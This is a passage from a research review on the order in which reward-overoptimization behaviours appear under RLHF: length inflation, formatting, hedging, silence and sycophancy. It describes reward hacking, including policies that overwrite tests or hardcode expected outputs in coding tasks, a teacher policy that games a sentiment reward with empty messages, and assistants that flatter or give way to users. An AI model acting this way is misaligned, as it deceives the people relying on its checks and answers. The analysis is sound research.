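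All of these results come from one small model and one kind of task. The researchers planted the patterns, and most of them are tricks for fooling a judge, with no counterpart among the six behaviors. The exceptions include random characters, a form of incoherence, and a short phrase repeated several times. In the main runs, the planted text replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six further runs with only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, exposure again identified the first pattern every time.

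Base rates predict onset less well across runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding problems that a model could pass by cheating, for example by overwriting the tests. It defined onset as the first step at which half of the responses cheated, the same threshold as η*. A policy that cheated more before training could take longer to reach onset. With the starting policy fixed, changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of responses per problem also moved the onset. More responses per problem made it earlier, as expected if rare exploits have to be sampled before they can spread. Chance alone had a large effect. Estimates of a recipe's typical onset from five runs were off by about 24% when tested on five other runs of the same recipe.

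These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a run, where they all share the same recipe. But a 24% difference is large enough to reverse the order of two behaviors whose predicted onsets are close. Deng and colleagues also describe an environment where a solution could pass by satisfying only the example tests shown in the prompt. Ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common. Programs with the expected outputs written into them were much rarer, but they came to dominate. A plausible reason is that writing in the outputs works every time, while an ordinary wrong program passes only by luck.

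### Saying nothing is cheap

The argument that gibberish comes last assumes that degenerate behavior requires a large KL divergence. The strongest challenge to this argument comes from Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), who argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a simple behavior can require only a small KL divergence even if no person would ever engage in it.

The experiment is a chat between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without chat training, writes the student's lines. The policy, trained with PPO, writes the teacher's lines and has the same Mixtral model as its base policy. After each student reply, a small classifier rates how positive it sounds, from 0 to 1, and the teacher receives that rating as its reward. The chat ends at 256 tokens.

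The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token, but every setting failed: either the penalty stopped mattering once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, or it was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They therefore gave the teacher a hard *KL budget* for the whole conversation. At each token, the policy chooses how much of its remaining budget to spend on departing from the base policy. Over the first half of training, they raised the budget gradually from zero to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. They report three runs with each budget, excluding a fourth 10-nat run that earned much less reward than the others.

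With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tends to reply with an empty message too, which the classifier rates as neutral, for a score of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the teacher can fit many of them into 256 tokens, and it changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Nearly all of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its whole budget on switching to empty messages, but some of its turns still contained text. In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

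Staying silent for a whole conversation takes little KL divergence because a language model continues patterns. Suppose that the base model leaves a turn empty 1% of the time, so forcing an empty turn adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. Forcing 50 empty turns independently would add 230 nats. But if the model expects more silence after four empty turns, the remaining 46 add almost nothing, and the total is about 18 nats. These numbers are invented, but the experiment shows the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues also retrained the teacher on chats twice as long with the same total KL budget. Silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the budget per token had halved. They conclude that developers should watch total KL divergence, not KL divergence per token.

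A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to fully adopt only behavior with a base probability of at least 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." The base model therefore probably gives silence a much higher probability than its frequency in the training data. They explain that a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out simple behaviors, so reinforcement learning can amplify them. For an idealized predictor, they prove that after an unprecedented event, the KL divergence required to switch to a near-optimal policy has an upper limit that depends on how simply the event and the reward can be described. More human data does not directly raise that limit. They acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory, because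 silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns.

A degenerate behavior with a cost of 10 nats and a premium of 5 has η* = 2.0, so it takes over before lists do. If every turn earns a reward, the premium can also grow with the length of the conversation, while the cost is mostly incurred once. The claimed order therefore groups together two different kinds of degenerate behavior. An arbitrary nonsense string has a high cost and is hard to find, but neither may be true of silence or a repeated phrase, since a base model sometimes produces short versions of both and tends to continue them.

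The experiment differs considerably from ordinary RLHF. The reward came from a sentiment classifier rather than a model of human preferences, and it arrived after every turn, whereas an RLHF reward model usually gives one score to one response. The base policy was not fine-tuned on demonstrations of helpful answers, and such fine-tuning would probably make silence rarer. Cohen and colleagues also describe only the trained policies, so the experiment shows that the teacher could stay silent without losing much reward, but not whether it went through padding or flattery first.

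## Does length inflation come first?

Of the six behaviors, length inflation has the strongest evidence for appearing first. Answers grew longer during reinforcement learning in studies from 2023 and 2026 that used different models, reward models and algorithms, and they often kept growing for the whole run. But most of these studies tracked only length and reward, so they provide little evidence on whether another behavior appears sooner.

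### How much of the reward gain is length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used PPO to train three policies from fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, an open model from early 2023. Each policy had its own preference data. For WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. For Stack, upvotes on technical questions were used in place of comparisons. For RLCD, a language model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately unhelpful one.

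"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" (Singhal et al., 2023) measures how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting answers into 20-token buckets and comparing the average reward in each bucket before and after training. If 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1 both before and after training, a policy that switches from short answers to long ones gains a full point without getting better at either length. Only the gain within buckets is independent of length.

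| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Same share, KL coefficient three times larger | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few buckets held answers from both policies. Singhal and colleagues therefore also ran a version with a stronger KL penalty. The Stack policy may have gained more from other features because its answers were already close to the 256-token limit and couldn't get much longer. The method also counts gains from anything that accompanies length, such as lists, as gains from length.

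A second experiment replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which rewards answers only for being close to a target length L. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer earns 1 and a 78-token answer earns 0.5. A panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models preferred answers from the policy trained this way to the starting policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For PPO with the real reward models, the rates were 58%, 58% and 63%.

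The judges probably favor longer answers, but that can't fully explain the length-only reward's advantage. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. The length-only reward also lost most of its advantage in those two settings without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with actual description. If so, a policy trained only for length can change in other ways too.

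### Why reward models favor length

The section on training dynamics in Singhal and colleagues' paper covers the training of the reward model, before any policy training, so it doesn't show when length rises. They trained each reward model for five epochs (passes through the data) and tracked the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer in every comparison. Most gaps stayed near zero, meaning the model never learned to tell those answers apart. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, even when people had chosen the shorter one.

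A weak preference for longer answers in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72. That reward model predicted only 61.5% of held-out comparisons correctly, not much better than always picking the longer answer. Longer answers therefore tend to earn more reward from the policy's first update. The analysis does not compare this incentive with the rewards for hedging or flattery.

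The correlation between length and reward is often much weaker. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model. They found that longer answers tended to score higher and called the relationship strong, but the rank correlations they reported were only 0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.26 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca.

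Length growth after PPO follows the opposite order: about 2% for BLOOMZ, 7% for LLaMA and 34% for Alpaca. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but a scatter plot of reward against length is a poor guide to how far length will grow. By the covariance rule, growth also depends on how widely lengths and rewards vary, which a correlation doesn't capture. The KL penalty also affects length. On a summarization task, Shen and colleagues got 51-token outputs with the penalty and 220-token outputs without it.

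### Length over a training run

In the PPO run that Shen and colleagues plotted with an ordinary reward model, length rose throughout. They also trained a reward model alongside a much smaller one meant to absorb the length bias, then discarded the smaller one. When they used the remaining model as the reward, length rose slightly and then levelled off.

These results come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Reward models have improved a lot since, but the pattern still appears in a March 2026 study. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 chat models with GRPO for 400 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2025. Responses grew longer throughout training. The table gives lengths and scores on two chat benchmarks, along with results for GR³, their method for controlling length.

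| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard: tokens | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard: score | 77.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval: tokens | 778 | 1,670 | 765 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval: score | 50.2 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard: tokens | 1,139 | 2,374 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard: score | 66.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval: tokens | 737 | 1,993 | 859 |
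| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval: score | 40.1 | 33.9 | 44.1 |

With GRPO, the smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length, but lost 6 on AlpacaEval, which does. Whether the model improved therefore depends on whether the score corrects for length.

GR³ multiplies each response's reward by 1/(1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄), where ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ is the average length of the responses to the same prompt. Li and colleagues multiply because a model can avoid a subtracted penalty by writing something short and useless. With multiplication, a short, bad answer still gets very little reward.

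For chat, GR³ sets α to 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as the average gets only about 0.13% less reward than an equally good answer of average length. It's surprising that such a small penalty prevents length from doubling. This is probably because GR³ passes the score difference between a response and a reference answer through the logistic function, which flattens out near 1. Once the policy beats the reference by 7 points, another point adds only about 0.0006 to the reward, less than the 0.0013 lost by doubling the length. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, which magnifies small differences. If this is right, much of the late growth in length under plain GRPO came from tiny differences in reward. It would also explain why length under GR³ first rose and then fell once the reward had stabilized.

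### What moves first when the policy has moved only a little

The covariance rule gives a way to test the claim on existing numbers. For small η, the average of a feature g shifts by η · Cov(g, r), and the KL divergence K is about η² · Var(r)/2. Eliminating η gives

shift in g, in standard deviations ≈ ρ · √(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between the feature and the reward. At the start of optimization, then, the feature with the highest correlation moves furthest for its spread. With ρ = 0.72 and K = 0.5 nats, average length rises by 0.72 standard deviations.

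If length has correlation ρ with the reward, a feature uncorrelated with length can have a correlation with the reward of at most √(1 − ρ²). Length is therefore certain to correlate more strongly with the reward than all such features only if ρ is above 0.707. The WebGPT reward model is just above this threshold at 0.72. RLCD (0.67) and Stack (0.55) are below it, and the correlations from Shen and colleagues are far below it. Length may well lead in those cases too, because another feature would need an unusually high correlation to beat it, but correlations this low don't guarantee it.

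The best direct evidence that length inflation comes first is from DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven KL coefficients. DPO has no separate reward model, but the log ratio between the trained policy's probability and the starting policy's acts as an implied reward. They regressed this log ratio on response length. The resulting R², the share of the log ratio's variance that length explains, corresponds to ρ² in the formula above.

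Length explained more of the log ratio in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and at every model size it explained more when the KL budget was small. So a policy that had changed only a little had changed largely in length, as expected if length inflation comes first. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, either in parameters or in KL budget, relies more on simple features.

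There are some problems with reading this as a sequence. In the ideal policy, the log ratio is η · r minus a constant for each prompt, so for a fixed reward and a fixed set of responses, its correlation with length should be about the same at every η. The decline at larger budgets must come from something else. DPO can learn a different implied reward at each KL coefficient, and the responses also differ because they were sampled from each trained model. Length is also the regression's only explanatory variable, so the remaining variation could come from lists, flattery, better summaries or noise.

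Rafailov and colleagues also tried a length-corrected version of DPO, and its win rate still fell as the KL budget grew. The model was therefore exploiting something other than length at larger budgets, but they did not identify it.

### Three reasons answers get longer

Reward model bias is the usual explanation, and the cleanest test of it changes the preference data and leaves the rest of the training alone. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer answers won as often as shorter ones at each difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward dropped from 0.55 to −0.09. The trained policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the 203 it started with, and the simulated judges preferred them to standard PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same treatment only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens.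 The bias there must have a source beyond the simple imbalance in the data. (Length penalties, which act on the policy's reward instead, are a separate matter.)

Some longer answers are also better. In one of the printed WebGPT examples, the question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the policy picked paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, then added several sentences of padding about why a magnet can't sort glass, cups, sand or salt. The GR³ results suggest that padding made up most of the added length in Li and colleagues' runs, since the 8-billion-parameter model gained slightly more on both benchmarks with almost no change in length.

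The optimizer is a third possible cause of length inflation. Some versions of GRPO divide each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers are equally far below the group's average reward, but one has 50 tokens and the other has 500, the update pushes down each token of the short answer ten times as hard. The division therefore favors long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones, and the two effects cancel if correctness is unrelated to length.

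Dividing each answer's update by its length in tokens can make a policy wordier even when longer answers get lower rewards on average. Suppose half of the answers are correct and all of these have 200 tokens, while the wrong ones are split evenly between 50 and 500 tokens. The wrong answers are longer on average, so an update without the division makes answers shorter. With the division, the update makes them longer, because it mostly penalizes the 50-token answers.

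The GRPO formula that Li and colleagues give has no such division, so this effect probably played no part in their results. They do mention the related problem that a long response spreads the learning signal over many tokens that contributed little, but they use it to explain why GR³ sometimes beats GRPO on quality, not why length grows.

Li and colleagues' math experiments show that length can grow without a reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Its responses on MATH500, a set of competition problems, grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder AIME problems, its responses got shorter. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of growth to long chains of reasoning that slightly raise the chance of a correct answer, but an optimizer effect would produce the same numbers.

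### Is length first, or just easiest to measure?

Counting tokens takes little compute and needs no judge, so researchers can measure length at every training step. The training curves in these studies show length, reward and sometimes KL divergence, but not the frequency of lists, hedges or flattery. Li and colleagues' plots, for example, would not show flattery even if it had started at step 10.

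Length inflation would not come first by every criterion. If onset means doubling, it never began on Stack. On Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers ended at 2.0 times their original length, so if length on these prompts grew steadily, as it did in training, it doubled only at the very end of the run. A behavior that rose from 5% to 10% of responses at any earlier point would have come first.

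An upper limit on answer length can also make length inflation appear to come first. Once answers reach the limit, length has to stop rising, while lists or flattery can keep increasing. A plot would then show length leveling off before the others, even if all of them started rising at the same step.

KL divergence is an awkward axis here too, because the same value can occur twice in one run with two different policies. In Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, KL divergence usually fell during the second half of training, as the KL penalty pulled the policy back towards its starting point.

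In one run, strange outputs seem to have appeared without length inflation first. Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO against a reward model for harmlessness alone, whose scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), probably because a short refusal is often the safest reply. The answers did not get longer, but the outputs "started to look strange eventually". They don't describe the outputs further, so it's unclear whether "strange" means incoherent, repetitive or something else.

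Gao and colleagues' sponge riddle is a smaller counterexample. The answers that best-of-n selects get longer between n = 10 and n = 100 but do not lengthen steadily after that, even up to n = 30,000 (about 9.3 nats of KL divergence). However, this is a single question, and a riddle with a short answer leaves little reason to write more. Optimized policies in their other experiments did write overlong answers.

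Length could still be a cause of later failures, even if it does not strictly come first. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, then checked the policy's responses for tokens to which this model gave almost no probability. The proxy and gold reward models agreed on whether a response was better than the starting policy's answer about 76% of the time when the response contained no such tokens, but only 58% of the time, not far above chance, when it contained at least one.

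Dai and colleagues found that with standard methods, the number of strange tokens per response rose sharply as overoptimization set in. Because they count per response, longer answers will contain more of these tokens even if the writing is no stranger. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being strange, a 100-token answer contains at least one about 10% of the time, and a 400-token answer about 33% of the time. If length does grow early, it could also make other exploits more likely by producing responses that the reward model scores unreliably. No one seems to have tested this by holding length fixed and counting the strange tokens again.

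Token counts also don't show other changes in behavior. In another WebGPT example, someone asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training, the policy answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote seven sentences, with phrases such as "there may also be", "some people may simply" and "it appears to be mostly". On Stack, one trained answer has numbered points with bold labels, while the earlier answer to the same question had none. These are a few printed samples from the end of training, so they can't show which change came first.

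## When do hedging, lists and headings appear?

In the claimed order, answers become longer and more hedged at the start of training, and lists and headings follow. Formatting becomes more common under most reward models, but this can happen without answers getting longer. Hedging doesn't fit this order well, because reward models penalize answers that admit uncertainty. Other kinds of hedging, such as vague wording and the qualifiers that come with extra sentences, could still increase early.

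### How strongly do reward models prefer formatting?

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested preference models on 200 pairs of answers for each formatting pattern. One answer in each pair contained the pattern, and the other was the same answer with the pattern removed. An unbiased model would pick the formatted version about half the time.

| Preference model | Picks bold version | Picks list version |
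|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (as a judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% |

ArmoRM almost always rewards bold text but neither rewards nor penalizes lists, so "heavy formatting" covers several behaviors that can start at different times. Bold text can also outweigh content. GPT-4 ranked one answer about the length of a building's shadow below another, but reversed the ranking when the first answer's key phrases were put in bold.

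In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature and leave the rest unchanged. The preference models they tested chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1%. This weighs against the claim that length comes first, at least when the extra length is pure padding.

A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how large it is. A reward model that added 0.01 points to every answer with a list would score the list version higher every time but barely affect the policy. How quickly a behavior becomes more common depends on how much extra reward it gets, which these test results don't include.

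One argument for length coming first is that a policy with little room to change relies on simple features. Formatting is a simple feature too. *SteerRM* (2026) finds that reward models represent formatting cues in their early layers, in features that transfer well between models.

### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on preference data from which they had removed every response with the pattern. They then mixed in a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the pattern.

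| Share of biased pairs added | Picks bold version | Picks list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. A clear bias toward lists appeared with less data than a clear bias toward bold text, but at 0.70% the bias toward bold was stronger.

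Ordinary preference data contain far more of this signal. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons and found that when only one answer was structured, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of this preference is deliberate. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told annotators that major differences in readability and formatting justify the strongest level of preference, and that they should lean towards the shorter answer in a tie. In the general-topic part of the data, preferred answers had almost three times as many headings as rejected ones but were only 8.7% longer.

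A taste for lists doesn't have to be a mistake by the reward model for lists to take over. Of the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, structure was the one on which reward models agreed most with people, with about 15% disagreement. By the preference formula, a 65.5% choice rate corresponds to a premium of 0.64. If 10% of the base policy's answers contain lists, half of them do at η = 3.4, and 98.5% do at η = 10. People who like lists two times out of three would then get them nearly every time. (This assumes the same premium on every prompt. A good reward model would give lists a larger premium on prompts that suit them, and the 65.5% also reflects anything else that made structured answers better.)

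### What happens as optimization increases?

Zhang and colleagues plotted the share of formatted answers against n in best-of-n sampling, which is the closest thing here to a curve of formatting against optimization. With a reward model biased towards lists and bold text, the share of answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%, and the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%. The shares also rose with a reward model whose training data contained no formatted responses. But the starting model, Llama-3-8B-it, already used lists in more than half of its answers, so the curve starts too late to show when formatting first appears.

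They therefore started the training experiments from a policy that used much less formatting. They compared ordinary DPO, PPO, and an iterative version of DPO that repeatedly samples new answers from the current policy and has the reward model label them.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
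| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

After the first of its three rounds, iterative DPO had trained on a third of the prompts and was already about as biased toward formatting as ordinary DPO was after training on all of them. So formatting increased early in that run and kept increasing.

It is harder to say which pattern came first. Under iterative DPO, lists gained 29 percentage points and bold text gained 27, but the log-odds of bold text rose by about 4.6 and those of lists by only 1.2. If the ideal-policy formula applied, the extra reward for bold text would be almost four times that for lists. Yet in matched pairs, the reward model picked the bold version 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time. Win rates therefore reveal little about the size of the extra reward, although bold text may also have gained from other features that accompany it. The results don't include answer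 lengths, so they can't show whether either pattern appeared before or after answers grew longer.

Formatting can also decrease as responses get longer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write essays of about 1,000 words on ten topics. The base version used 28 markdown features in total, and the tuned version used 5, even though it wrote about 13% more words. Ten essays are a small sample, essays rarely call for lists, and the comparison covers all the training between the two versions.

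More formatting isn't always degradation, either. Lambert compares three open models before and after DPO on 16 prompts. Before DPO, the answers tend to be a single block of prose. Afterwards, they open with a definition and continue with headings and numbered lists. In his view, they keep the same facts and are easier to read. A rising share of lists therefore doesn't by itself show that overoptimization has begun. Telling when the lists stop helping requires a separate measure of quality.

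### Do lists follow length or come with it?

A reward for lists alone can make answers longer, as in the earlier example. A reward for length alone can also make lists more common, because long answers contain more lists. Suppose that 10% of short answers and 30% of long ones contain lists, and that training reduces the share of short answers from 70% to 20%. The share of all answers with lists then rises from 16% to 26%, even though the policy is no more likely to use a list at either length.

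To separate the two, researchers can sort answers into length buckets, as Singhal and colleagues did for reward, and compare the share of answers with lists in each bucket before and after training. In the example above, that share would not change within any bucket. Researchers should also check whether answers without lists got longer.

None of the studies here runs this test over the course of training. Some benchmarks make the problem worse by combining length and markdown. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, builds a test set from pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown. A reward model that fails on those pairs could be overrating either one.

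*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the largest attempt to separate them. It analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. After accounting for which models wrote the answers, it estimated how much a difference of one standard deviation in each feature raises the odds of winning.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
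|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |

Most of the apparent advantage of lists comes from features that accompany them. Bold text keeps much more of its advantage. The last column uses a slightly smaller set of votes. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that longer answers may also be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove some real differences in quality.

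If a reward model learned these preferences exactly, a policy would gain almost nothing by adding lists to an otherwise unchanged answer. Yet most reward models in the paired tests score the list version higher. One explanation is that they learned to reward lists for the qualities that tend to come with them, which turns a harmless correlation into an exploit. However, the human judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' paired test also mostly preferred the list versions, so it isn't settled whether people like lists for their own sake.

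For trained policies, the best evidence comes from Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against three different reward models and counted characters, headings, bold markers and list items. Dividing their counts for Arena-Hard by the length of the answers gives the density of each feature:

| Reward model | Average characters | Headings per 1,000 characters | Bold markers per 1,000 | List items per 1,000 |
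|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 3,020 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| English | 10,203 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Older baseline | 3,558 | 0.70 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Multilingual | 2,946 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

With the English reward model, the number of list items rose from 10.2 to 23.7 per answer, but the answers more than tripled in length, so lists became less dense. Headings became more than four times as dense. A plot of the list item count alone could therefore be misleading about list overuse. With the older baseline model, length rose by only 18% and list items by 54%, so lists became denser.

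The multilingual reward model gives the clearest case of formatting increasing without length. Headings rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per answer while answers became slightly shorter. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the multilingual preference data, in which preferred answers had 3.6 times as many headings as rejected ones but were only 3.6% longer.

These figures compare the start of training with one later checkpoint, so we can't tell from them which feature changed first within a run. The later checkpoint came at step 430 for the English reward model and at about step 100 for the others, so part of the difference between runs could be due to the amount of training. Measuring density also controls for length less precisely than comparing answers of equal length. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps, so anyone with those checkpoints could plot how each feature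 changed during training.

Lists and headings might also help explain seemingly conflicting results about length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school math problems and used a language model to pad the correct answers from about 171 words to 477. Several of the newer reward models penalized the padding. Three of the five belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, yet answers doubled in length when Li and colleagues trained chat models against a member of that family. Reward models may favor length on chat prompts but not on math problems. Or the extra length may have come with headings, lists or additional content that the reward model scored highly. Comparing the list share at equal lengths in those runs would help decide between these explanations.

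### Hedging is at least three behaviors

| Kind | Invented sample | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | "Probably ten minutes, but I'm not sure how large your eggs are." | Reward models penalize it, so it should become rarer. |
| Disclaimer or refusal | "As an AI language model, I cannot judge whether an egg is safe to eat." | It depends heavily on what developers asked for. |
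| Vague wording | "Results could vary depending on a number of factors." | Some reward models favor it, so it could grow. |

The evidence on stated uncertainty is the strongest, and it contradicts the claimed order. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) used an open reward model from OpenAssistant to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying only the phrasing. Plain answers ("It's Nouakchott") averaged 4.03, answers expressing certainty averaged 0.82, and answers expressing uncertainty averaged −1.86.

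By the preference formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and uncertain answers means that labelers should choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets used to train this reward model, people chose uncertain texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is loose because the datasets and the capital-city test involve different kinds of answers, but the reward model seems to have turned a mild dislike into a severe penalty. If 10% of the base policy's answers expressed uncertainty and this penalty applied to all of them, the share would fall to about 0.6% by η = 0.5.

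Newer reward models still penalize uncertainty. All five that Fein and colleagues tested, including OpenAssistant's, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had the uncertain phrasing, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. So developers seem to have had more success removing the bias towards length, which they have sometimes reversed, than the bias against uncertainty.

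Trained policies have changed in the direction that this penalty predicts. Zhou and colleagues prompted three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to express their confidence when answering exam questions: a base model, one fine-tuned on demonstrations, and one trained with RLHF. The first two expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF model did the opposite. The comparison covers different stages of training, though in three separate models, and it shows expressed confidence rising where the claimed order predicts more hedging.

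*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators found fewer errors in more assertive answers, and that Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call the model comparison preliminary because the models did not share a base model. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so stated uncertainty hasn't disappeared, but it is a weak guide to which answers are wrong.

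Early chat models reportedly hedged all the time, but some of that hedging was probably disclaimers and refusals, which can come from what developers asked for, as with Llama 2. Lambert notes that the refusal problem faded quickly. If optimization alone had caused the refusals, they should not have faded while developers went on using RLHF.

Vague wording is the kind of hedging that could grow under optimization. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the vague answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, mostly because the reward models favored them more than people did. For example, a vague answer might say that exercise "supports health", where a specific one would say that it reduces visceral fat. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalize vague claims less because they are harder to prove false. A vague answer may contain no words like "perhaps", in which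 case a detector that looks for expressions of uncertainty would miss it.

Hedging can also raise the reward when a judge checks individual claims. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to caption images, with a reward based on comparing the claims in different captions. To keep the policy from gaming the judge with systematic hedging, it multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1) for every ambiguous phrase beyond a permitted number, so five extra phrases cut the reward to about 61%. An ordinary reward model may already punish the same phrases, so whether hedging appears depends on how the reward treats an uncertain claim compared with a wrong one.

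Longer answers also contain more qualifiers such as "may" or "generally", even if the policy uses them at the same rate, and the same is true of strange tokens. That might be why hedging and length both come first in the claimed order. The free allowance in *ClaimDiff-RL* grows with caption length for a similar reason. A study of RLHF could correct for length by counting hedges per sentence, with separate counts for vague wording and stated uncertainty, since one may rise while the other falls.

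## When does sycophancy appear?

Models often show some sycophancy before reinforcement learning begins, and optimizing against a reward model then increases some forms of it and reduces others. This fits poorly with the claim that sycophancy appears after lists and headings. The best numerical evidence that it appears late is that people comparing answers only slightly prefer those that agree with the user, so the reward for agreeing may be small.

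### Four forms of sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured four forms of sycophancy in five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

| Form | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The user asks for comments on an argument, poem or math solution and mentions liking or disliking it. | Comments were more positive when the user liked the text and more negative when the user disliked it. |
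| Giving way | The user answers a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Assistants changed their first answer on 32% (GPT-4) to 86% (Claude 1.3) of questions. |
| Biased answers | The user suggests a wrong answer but adds "I'm really not sure". | Accuracy fell by up to 27% (Llama 2). |
| Mimicry | The user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet. | Assistants often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the poet when asked. |

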